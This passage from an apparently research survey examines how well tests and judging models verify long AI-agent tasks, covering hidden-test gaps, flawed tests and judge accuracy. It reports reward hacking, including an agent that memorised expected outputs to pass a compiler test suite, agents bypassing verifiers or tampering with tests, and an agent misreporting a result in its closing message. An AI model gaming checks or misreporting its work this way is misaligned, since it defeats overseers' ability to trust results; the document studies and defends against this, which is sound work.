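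### Cheating or inability?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the agent gamed its tests. But an agent may fail the held-out tests because it couldn't write a better program. The held-out tests are also harder, so an honest but limited agent would probably score lower on them even if it had never seen the visible ones.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction more carefully. Their main setting is an arithmetic puzzle whose answer a program can check exactly, so any attempt that passes the tests with a wrong answer must have interfered with the problem or the tests. They lost that certainty with ordinary coding problems. They point out that a solution can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so that result alone isn't evidence of hacking. They therefore had a model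 look for specific signs, such as values copied from the visible tests into the solution. Its labels agreed with human labels with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.81.

By that standard, most of the gap in *SpecBench* seems to come from inability. Zhao and colleagues sorted the finished programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more programs missed unusual cases or had features that worked alone but failed together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although models of every strength scored about equally well on the visible tests. If this pattern holds, newer models should do better on the same tasks.

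The rare exploits still matter because selection favours them. In one run on the C compiler task, an agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a version that had memorised the expected outputs and compiled nothing, a real case of the shortcut in the export example. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the outer loop kept it because its visible score was higher.

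For someone training an agent, a high score for a broken program is a false positive whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Closing a loophole stops an exploit, but it won't help an agent that doesn't know how to design a database.

### Short patches that pass and still fall short

Tests also make mistakes on small tasks. METR has compared test results with human review twice, and the changes in its first study were much larger than those in its second.

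In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the human author's tests, and passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

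| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole task. The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the core function worked, but passing them was almost no evidence about the rest of the work. However, the sample had only four passing submissions. Even if half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, a sample of four would include none that were fit about 6% of the time. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR's own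 staff reviewed the submissions.

The second study, from March 2026, used real maintainers and many more patches. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects, each with hidden tests from the human fix. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary.

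METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the test pass rate was still 24.2 points higher than the merge rate on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. Unlike a human contributor, the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show what the models could achieve with a reviewer's help.

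The human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines in the March sample and more than 500 in the August one. The difference between "half" and "none" is weak evidence of a trend with size, because the models, reviewers and standards all differed, and METR doesn't consider the two studies strictly comparable. But the March results do show that passing tests can mean much less than it seems to, even on small changes.

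Maintainers reject patches for poor style as well as for bugs, so merge decisions overstate how often tests accept code that doesn't work. Stricter tests give a better estimate. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the SWE-bench Verified suites by targeting untested code and by generating plausible wrong patches for the new tests to catch. The new suites rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old ones, and the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined 1,854 distinct passing patches for SWE-Gym, a training set. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. At least 26% were wrong, and another 37% were uncertain. The 19.78% and 26% are shares of accepted patches, so they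 give the tests' precision (about 80% and at most 74%), not their false-positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether the problem gets worse on harder tasks, measuring difficulty by how many of eight attempts passed. False positives made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at each difficulty level, so weak tests were common on both easy and hard tasks.

Similar problems appear outside coding. *Veritas* (2026) automatically altered the correct action sequences for 146 airline and banking tasks, in which an agent uses tools to serve a customer. The official checks accepted about half of the runs that skipped one required step or got one value slightly wrong. However, an automatic alteration doesn't always break anything. On a set of terminal tasks, the official tests accepted 44 altered solutions, and 34 of them met every requirement. Measuring false positives this way therefore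 requires inspecting the accepted runs before counting them as errors.

### Suites that agents can beat, and checks that stop them

A test suite may contain loopholes that ordinary attempts never find. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to pass the tests without doing the intended work. Across more than 40,000 attempts at 1,860 tasks from five public command-line benchmarks, they confirmed that agents could beat the tests on 331 tasks, or 18%. The rate ranged from 13% to 24% across the benchmarks. The most common method was a solution that passed every test but contained no real logic.

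This figure measures how many suites have a weakness that a determined agent can find. It doesn't measure how often an agent would exploit one without encouragement, and suites that survived may have weaknesses that nobody found. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the five sources, had 14 beatable tasks out of 89. Version 2.1 has since revised 28 of the 89 after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

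Longer tasks make shortcuts more attractive. On *SWE-Marathon*'s multi-hour tasks, Desai and colleagues found that attempts to cheat used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. Agents also have hours to inspect their environment, and some exploits took 30 to 40 steps to build.

Yet the benchmark's checks held. Desai and colleagues had a model review the trace and submitted work from 1,300 attempts and rate how suspicious each attempt was. In 13.8%, the agent did something that looked like the start of an exploit. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, the finished work contained a clear attempt to bypass the verifier, but none of these earned a reward. The rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.7 to 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26% for GPT-5.5, so a verifier that looks safe with one agent may face far more exploit attempts from another.

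Several layers of checks lie behind this result:

- **Before release**, agents with instructions to cheat attacked each task, and the maintainers fixed what they found. The project's history records 12 such repairs.
- **While the agent works**, the hidden tests stay out of its reach, and some tasks restrict access to the internet.
- **At scoring time**, programs check for signs of tampering, such as altered test files or build tools, and set the reward to zero if they find any.
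- **On some tasks with a user interface**, the model that operates the finished product catches faults that the tests miss. In one attempt at a chat application, the server passed its tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window.

The tests are often much denser than those in *SpecBench*. One task asks for a language server, a program that analyzes Java code for text editors, and compares its answers with those of an existing server in 68,186 cases. Comparison with a working program avoids much of the problem with pairs of features, because any new input can serve as a test without anyone working out the right answer. But the method requires a program that already does the job, which rules out most new work.

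Even if the 132 bypasses were independent samples, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A bypass that fooled both the verifier and the suspicion score would count as an honest success, and Desai and colleagues say they haven't measured how often their audit misses one. The result also covers only deliberate exploits, so it doesn't show how many passing programs contain ordinary bugs that the tests missed.

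The protection also depends on how the reward uses the checks. *SWE-Marathon* normally rewards an attempt only if it passes everything, and one agent received no reward for a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. A trainer might prefer to reward the share of tests passed, since complete successes are rare on tasks this long. But Desai and colleagues note that attempts caught cheating can still score well by that measure, because they fail only the check that caught them. A trainer who gives partial credit would therefore need to keep the rule that tampering reduces the total to zero.

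It is unclear whether this much protection can extend to the thousands of tasks used in training. Each of *SWE-Marathon*'s 20 tasks received a good deal of expert attention. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates part of this work by having one agent attack a verifier while another repairs it. On KernelBench, where every task involves writing fast programs for graphics processors, the repairs cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, they cut it only from 50% to 39%, probably because a repair for one KernelBench task works for the others, while many terminal tasks have their own weaknesses. Bercovich and colleagues also found that the exploits in their collection depended on the individual task, which made them harder to patch.

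### Tests that reject correct work

Adding tests reduces false positives but can create false negatives, because a test might require a particular error message or function name that the instructions never mention. Suppose each test has an independent 0.5% chance of including such a requirement. A suite of 20 tests then has a 10% chance of containing at least one unstated requirement, and a suite of 500 has a 92% chance. The 0.5% is invented, but in any suite where one failure is enough to lose the reward, adding tests raises the risk of rejecting a correct solution.

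*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that *SWE-ABS*, which tried to strengthen SWE-bench Verified, found new tests tied to details of the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. It had to revise or remove those tests before the main evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, on SWE-Gym. Its builders, like those of most such collections, had checked only that the original code fails the tests and the reference fix passes them. That shows that success is possible, but not that every correct fix succeeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore proceeded as follows:

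1. Two AI models read each check alongside the issue and flagged any that might reject a correct fix.
2. For each flagged check, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in the suspicious detail.
3. They ran the tests on the alternative. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that the model considered reasonable.

Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one such flaw. About half of the flawed tasks tested behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. The exact figure may be somewhat high, since two human reviewers both found that the instructions left the matter open for only 33 of 45 flagged checks. The flaws do affect results. In one task, adding a missing sentence to the instructions raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

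METR found far fewer false negatives in its March study. Maintainers would have accepted a patch that the tests rejected for only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and because the studies counted different things. METR counted real patches that the tests wrongly rejected, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks where the tests could reject some correct fix.

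Unfair tests can easily make a task look harder than it is. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had flawed tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from an earlier study show the same pattern, with 61% and 21%. Low success rates on long tasks may therefore be partly due to flawed tests.

The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, built a filter for such tasks, described in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The filter is an agent that explores a task's files, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. Against human labels, the version that did best on the second judgment had 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity, but 76% precision and 87% recall on whether the tests matched the instructions. The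 second judgment is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests actually cover. Like Zhang and colleagues, the team found that poor tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved.

Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. (The team also uses a monitor that penalises suspicious behaviour in the trace.)

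In a more controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 9 billion parameters on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, repeating each run three times. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping only the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain, because those tasks waste computing but rarely change the model. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves are harmful because their tests reward only the correct fixes that happen to match an unstated detail. These tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that the model learned from.

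The same study found no detectable benefit from reducing false positives, which seems to conflict with the argument that false positives are the greater danger on long tasks. But the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. The model also passed about half of its attempts before training, and under the equation from Rad and colleagues, false positives slow learning most when successes are rare. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks that an agent solves one time in a hundred.

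In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for both kinds of error when they generated training tasks from existing code. An agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent judged whether each solution met the instructions. The researchers discarded tasks if they found a fault in the tests. Training on 3,000 filtered tasks produced better results than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones in all three evaluations. The filtering also included other steps, such as removing leaked solutions and unstable environments, so better tests may explain only part of the improvement.

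One of those steps kept only the tasks that a strong model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This filter removes broken tests with little effort, and it works well enough for tasks of this size, where the median reference solution changes 142 lines. On tasks that take hours, it would also discard sound tasks that are too hard for the current model. In the SWE-Gym sample, the audit found no flaw in about a quarter of the tasks that the model never solved.

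## How far can a judging model be trusted as the episode gets longer?

A judging model can catch problems that nobody wrote a test for, but only if it notices the evidence in the trace. At 1,000 tokens a step, the full trace of the 60-step export episode is 60,000 tokens long, and the lines that show whether the dates came out right might take up 200 of them. In a longer episode, those lines would make up a smaller share of the trace.

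### What goes into a judge

A developer has to decide what the judge will see. Rosset and colleagues describe two older judges of web-browsing agents whose designers made nearly opposite choices. The WebVoyager judge gets the agent's final answer and its most recent screenshots (up to 30 by default), but no list of its actions. WebJudge gets the full list of actions and the screenshots that a model rated most relevant, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

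The judge may also get a rubric. Without one, it has to infer what success requires while reading the record.

A pointwise judge scores one episode at a time. A pairwise judge reads two attempts at the same task and picks the better one, which is often easier but requires more reading. Comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For attempts as long as the export episode, 56 comparisons require reading 6.7 million tokens, compared with 480,000 for scoring each attempt once.

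Finally, the judge can be an ordinary language model that explains its verdict, or a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number.

### How length hides the evidence

Shortening the record to fit the judge's input can remove the evidence it needs. Suppose one screenshot determines the correct verdict and is equally likely to come at any point in the episode. A judge that sees the last 30 screenshots will see it in 64% of episodes with 47 screenshots, but in 15% of episodes with 200.

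Evidence is spread unevenly through an episode. Rosset and colleagues found that in most episodes, later screenshots bear on later requirements. In one episode they analyse, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines and then buy it on Amazon. The screenshots that showed whether it chose the right product were among the first ten, and those about the purchase came at the end. Keeping only the last screenshots therefore tends to drop the evidence for the first requirements.

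Keeping the whole record creates a different problem because the judge must search through a lot of irrelevant material. The judge can easily rely on the agent's closing message instead. That message is short, comes last and directly addresses the task, but it may be wrong. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, though the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A judge could catch this error only by going back to the right screenshot.

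A long run of good work can also distract a judge from a failure at the end. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes an episode in which an agent helps hospital staff with a series of technical problems, then writes a script, at the user's request, to switch off a security check on the hospital's tablets. In episodes like this, judges often failed to penalise the final violation.

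People make similar mistakes. One reviewer hired by Rosset and colleagues trusted an agent that was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results.

### Accuracy on pairs of episodes

To measure how well judges handle whole episodes, Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs in which one attempt is better than the other. The tasks involve planning with tools, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when the available tools can't help. The researchers made the pairs as follows:

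1. Several models attempted each task. About 70% of the attempts in the final set are unaltered, and the rest contain deliberate faults, often small edits to a good attempt.
2. Three model verdicts scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and the median became its score.
3. The researchers paired a high-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one, controlling for length and style, and dropped the pair if another model comparison disagreed with the order.

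Two people also reviewed 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task. But this measures agreement between the two reviewers, and the labels came mainly from models. If long episodes confuse models in general, some labels on the longest pairs may be wrong too.

Wang and colleagues tested 21 judges and reward models. The language model Qwen-Plus had the best average accuracy, at 70.0%, and the best scalar reward model scored 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Many of the models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

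A judge with 70% accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs can still be useful. In a separate test, judges chose among four attempts at each task in a tool-calling benchmark. Random choice scored 49.3 and perfect choice would have scored 61.5. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the score was 55.1, about half of the possible gain over random choice.

The evaluators' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Pairwise language-model judges lost accuracy faster than scalar reward models.

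However, the longest single attempt in the benchmark, including tool descriptions, has 29,622 tokens, so an input above 32,000 tokens must combine two attempts. A scalar model reads attempts one at a time and never receives an input that long. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much text each kind of evaluator has to read at once.

Few pairs can be that long. The benchmark's length statistics give the average and longest attempt in each group of tasks, from which one can work out the following limits:

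| Task group | Pairs | Average tokens per pair | Longest possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | 361 | 9,007 | 46,838 |
| Hard planning, one user request | 158 | 8,695 | 35,609 |
| Hard planning, several requests | 73 | 13,077 | 34,147 |
| All other groups | 579 | 2,433 to 6,836 | 21,863 |

Only the first three groups can contain pairs above 32,000 tokens. Since the average error-recovery pair has 9,007 tokens, at most 9,007/32,000, or 28%, of those pairs can be above 32,000. With the same calculation for the other two groups, the ceiling is about 170 pairs, or 15% of the benchmark. The real number must be far smaller, because the ceiling assumes that all the other pairs in these groups have no text. If there were 25 pairs above 32,000 tokens, each accuracy score on them would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a score slightly below 50% would be little evidence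 that a judge does worse than chance.

Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture. Episodes range from 2 to 64 turns, with a median of 9.

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

By this measure, the language-model judges did better on the longest episodes than on the shortest, while the scalar models fell almost to chance. The mix of tasks probably explains part of this. Very short episodes mostly come from the group where no tool can help, and many judges do poorly on that group for reasons unrelated to length.

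Harder planning tasks also tend to have longer episodes. On planning tasks with several user requests, GPT-5's score as a judge fell from 64.0% on the easy ones to 45.8% on the hard ones, which have nearly twice as many tokens. Qwen-Plus scored about 68% on both, so not every judge does worse on longer, harder episodes.

All these episodes are short by current standards. The longest attempt in the benchmark is about half as long as the trace of the 60-step export episode.

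### What judges reward by mistake

Wang and colleagues also looked at why judges chose the worse attempt, and several of the errors they describe could do more harm in long episodes.

The first is effort bias. When no available tool could help, judges often preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls to one that answered directly. In training, this would reward an agent for adding useless steps, and a longer task gives it more chances to do so.

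Judges also missed changes to the instructions. Suppose the user tells the bookkeeping agent at step 40 to export only the unpaid invoices. One attempt ignores this and neatly finishes the original plan, while another follows the new instruction less tidily. In cases like this, weak judges often preferred the first attempt, apparently because its tool calls had succeeded. An agent that works for hours may receive several such changes, and a judge has to know which instruction applied at each point.

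Judges also gave credit for retrying after an error even when the agent had repeated exactly the same failing call. Wang and colleagues don't say how often each of these mistakes occurred, so it's hard to tell which matters most.

Judges also have biases that affect short answers. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, cite earlier evidence that a judge's verdict can depend on the order and length of the answers, and that models can favour their own writing. The order bias is the easiest to deal with. Wang and colleagues showed each pair to the pairwise judges twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. A model's bias towards its own writing is a greater concern when a developer uses the same model as agent and judge.

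### A steep drop that may not come from length

The most striking evidence that judges get worse on long episodes comes from real web agents, but the cause is unclear. In 2025, Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench, for which experts labelled 1,302 episodes by agents running on four models, with tasks from five benchmarks. Rosset and colleagues report that no judging model had a precision above 70%.

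That is less alarming than it sounds, because only 27% of the episodes succeeded. A judge that accepts 80% of successes and 13% of failures has a precision of 70% at that success rate, but would have a precision of 86% if half the episodes succeeded.

The expert labels also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 episodes labeled "success", and the expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

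Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, quote a later analysis of the same data. It gives each judge's true-positive rate by length of episode:

| Judge | Shortest third | Longest group |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Ameur and colleagues give no reference for this analysis and didn't rerun it. They call the longest third of episodes "long or capped", where "capped" means the episode reached the step limit.

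The longest group is very likely all 707 of the 1,302 episodes that went over their step limit. In a separate count, Rosset and colleagues found that 44 of those 707 succeeded, and the three rates in the last column are exactly what 8, 16 and 21 acceptances out of 44 would give. The group would then hold more than a third of all episodes, which could happen if many tied for longest.

If so, the table compares episodes that the agent chose to end with episodes that the limit cut off, and these differ in more than length. Agents succeeded in 52.4% of the episodes they ended and 6.2% of those cut off. The 44 successes among the cut-off episodes are also unusual, because the agent reached the goal but didn't stop. Such an episode may have no closing message, and its last screenshot may no longer show the result. A judge could reject it for either reason, however short it was. Judges may also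 treat the cutoff itself as a sign of failure, which would be correct for 94% of these episodes.

Ameur and colleagues don't claim that length causes the drop. They have planned an experiment that shows judges different versions of the same episode, but haven't run it yet. As a simpler precaution, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) included successes with many steps and failures with few among the test episodes in *AJ-Bench*, so that a judge couldn't use length as a clue.

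Whatever the cause, the three judges would give a poor reward for episodes like these. Youden's J can't be higher than the true-positive rate, so in the longest group its upper limit is between 0.18 and 0.48, depending on the judge.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict may not help, because voting removes random variation but reinforces consistent mistakes. Ameur and colleagues show that when the verdicts are independent, voting raises accuracy that is already above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. With three votes, a judge that is right 70% of the time on some type of episode would be right 78% of the time, but one that accepts only 36% of successes, like GPT-4o in the table, would accept 30%.

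### A judge that collects evidence before it decides

Judges can recover some of this lost accuracy if they search the record more carefully. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for agents that browse the web, works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the instructions alone. It hasn't seen the episode, so it can't adjust the criteria to suit what the agent did.
2. A model scores the agent's actions and messages against the rubric without looking at any screenshots.
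3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, with one call per screenshot.
4. For each criterion, the verifier selects the few most relevant screenshots and records what they show.
5. It drops criteria that turned out not to apply, such as the price of a seat on a flight that doesn't exist, and checks the rubric's other assumptions.
6. A model scores the rubric again with the evidence from the screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts. A difference from the score in step 2 can reveal a false claim.
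7. A model looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate, such as an item that the agent put in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare prices.
8. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Screenshots from any point in the episode can affect the result, and no single call has to examine all of them. An episode with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, 47 of which rated one screenshot each. If the episode were twice as long, the verifier would need 47 more of these single-screenshot calls, but step 6 would still use at most 15 screenshots. The text record of the agent's actions would keep growing, though, so the design only partly removes the problem of length.

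Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in kappa during development to better rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements the user never mentioned. One task was to find a concert and some of the performers' songs. The rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so a successful attempt failed with 5 points out of 9. Without the invented requirements, it passed with 5 out of 6.

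Another problem was that one mistake could cost points several times. An agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two bands had the longest surname, and it picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric takes off points for the wrong choice but not for the later search, which was correct given that choice. Otherwise, an early slip in a long task could lower the score on every criterion that follows. (The task still counts as a failure, since the user got the wrong answer.)

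Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with the two older judges on two sets of human-labelled episodes. J below follows from their error rates.

| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 episodes | False-positive rate | J | Kappa, 106 episodes | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 28% | 0.54 |
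| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 40% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 26% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 8% | 0.61 |

The Universal Verifier accepts very few failed attempts, which is especially valuable on long tasks where most attempts fail. The tradeoff is that it rejects about a third of the successful ones.

A newer model also made the older judges much stricter. With GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier's design seems to matter apart from the model it runs on. With the older GPT-4o, it had a J of 0.52 on the first set, higher than either older judge had with GPT-5.2.

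But neither set of episodes is an entirely fair test. Rosset and colleagues used the 140 episodes to develop the verifier, so its results there are probably too good. For the 106 episodes, outside reviewers gave their own verdicts, then revised them after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons, and the figures in the table use the revised verdicts.

The verifier agreed with the reviewers' original labels with a kappa of only 0.39, and rejected 62% of the episodes they considered successful. The reviewers agreed with one another more often, with a kappa of 0.57 on the original labels. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the revised labels.

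The original labels may have been too generous. Reviewers changed 34 verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had pointed out a fault. The Porsche mistake was one of the 31. But people can also defer to a confident explanation, so the verifier's true accuracy probably lies between the two results.

The choice of judge can greatly change how capable an agent appears. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B, a small web agent, had a success rate of 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier.

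Rosset and colleagues argue that judges that look at only part of an episode do worse on long ones. They show that a better design reduces errors overall, but they don't report accuracy by length, so it's unclear whether errors still increase as episodes get longer.

### Judges that can inspect the result

Even a perfect reading of the trace may leave the outcome uncertain. For example, a screenshot can show the edited text of a note without showing whether the agent saved the change. A judge with access to the computer can open the file to check.

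Shi and colleagues measured how much this kind of access helps. Their benchmark has 516 attempts at 155 tasks that involve web searches, files, databases and office software. For tasks that change files, databases or documents, they replay the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge can then inspect with tools. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Judging model | Without tools | With tools |
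|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points to each of the two models. GPT-5-mini gained from 2 points on database tasks to 31 on presentations. A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro without them did better than GPT-5-mini with them.

The absolute scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 67 if half the attempts succeed. Allowing more rounds of inspection raised the scores, but more reasoning only sometimes helped. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort, compared with 72.4 at low and 73.8 at high.

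To give the judge access, the developer also has to preserve or rebuild the final state of every episode. For the office tasks, Shi and colleagues ran each replay on its own cloud machine.

Sanayei and colleagues go further with SAURON, where the judge can rely only on claims that a separate check has confirmed. An investigating model searches the trace and the final state with small queries, such as one that finds an account lookup and another that reads the balance it returned. It then proposes a claim and points to the evidence. A separate component retrieves that evidence and checks the claim, using a program for exact values and another model for anything that needs interpretation. The investigator can mark a criterion as met or unmet only if confirmed claims support the verdict.

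The test of SAURON used 100 episodes from a simulated personal assistant, with human labels for 2,586 criteria. The typical episode had 53 recorded events, about as long as the export example. All the judges ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 here measures how well a judge finds unmet criteria.

| Judge | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | $298 |
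| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Final response only | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | $235 |

Three of the four judges that could inspect the state did far better than Autorubric, which received only the agent's response. But access alone isn't enough, because Agent-as-a-Judge, which was designed for code-generation tasks, had the lowest score even though it could inspect both the state and the trace.

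The judges differed more clearly when tested on deliberate faults. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of episodes, each with a clean version and one with an added fault, such as a false claim or a change the agent appeared to save but that never took effect. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf, even with the full trace, detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. It had access to both the trace and the final state but evidently didn't compare them reliably. It did especially badly when the two disagreed, and for changes that never took effect, it flagged the clean version more often than the faulty one.

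One result suggests that long inputs are not the main problem, at least for episodes of about 50 events. When Sanayei and colleagues put the whole trace in SAURON's input instead of making it search, F1 rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. For a strong model at this length, small queries mainly save money, while accuracy depends on access to the right evidence.

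The saving depends on what the judge has to confirm. A judge needs to find only one event to confirm that an agent looked up an account, but it may have to read the whole trace to confirm that the agent never made a certain kind of mistake. When Sanayei and colleagues asked SAURON to rule out 21 types of error in recorded traces, it was more accurate than the simpler judges but cost about twice as much.

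A judge can also abstain when the evidence doesn't settle the question, as the verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does. This verifier checks agents that use phones and computers. It first explores the application to learn, for example, where notes are stored, and then writes its rubric and gathers evidence. It doesn't accept the agent's own statement that it has finished as proof.

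Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that makes a single pass over the recorded screenshots, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. The figures below count an abstention as a rejection, and J is again calculated from the reported error rates.

| Environment | False positives, single pass | False positives, VeriCUA | J, single pass | J, VeriCUA | Episodes VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
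| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 0.54 | 0.80 | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 0.47 | 0.57 | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 70% |

VeriCUA cut false positives by half or more, and its J was higher even though it left 18% to 30% of episodes undecided. A trainer could exclude those episodes instead of giving them a reward of zero. But if the undecided episodes are mostly the long ones, the agent would get little training on the tasks that are hardest to judge.

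When VeriCUA could inspect the machine, it was 3.6 to 9.5 percentage points more accurate than the best competing judge. With only a recording, its lead was 1.4 to 4.7 points. Sun and colleagues also gave a simple judge more of the final screenshots, which helped on difficult episodes but not enough to match VeriCUA.

These studies don't report accuracy by length either, but SAURON's results suggest one way longer tasks could still lead to more errors. Longer tasks usually have more requirements, and each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. SAURON disagreed with the human labels on only 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In most of these cases it applied the criterion more strictly than the human labelers did, and overall it rejected about 2.7% of the criteria they considered met.

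Suppose an episode earns a reward only if the judge accepts every criterion, and that the judge's mistakes are independent. A fully successful episode with 26 criteria, the average in this test, would then earn the reward about half the time. One with 100 criteria would earn it only 7% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster in particular episodes, which would make the real figures higher. But even a judge that assesses about 97% of individual criteria correctly can reject most of the successes on a large task, just as a long test suite can reject correct work because of one unfair test.

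## What does the execution trace add, and where does it mislead?

The trace of the export episode records step 22, which broke the dates, and step 31, which repaired them. A single verdict on the episode gives no information about either step. A developer can use the trace to score each step, work out which actions made the final check pass or fail, or catch misconduct that isn't visible in the finished product.

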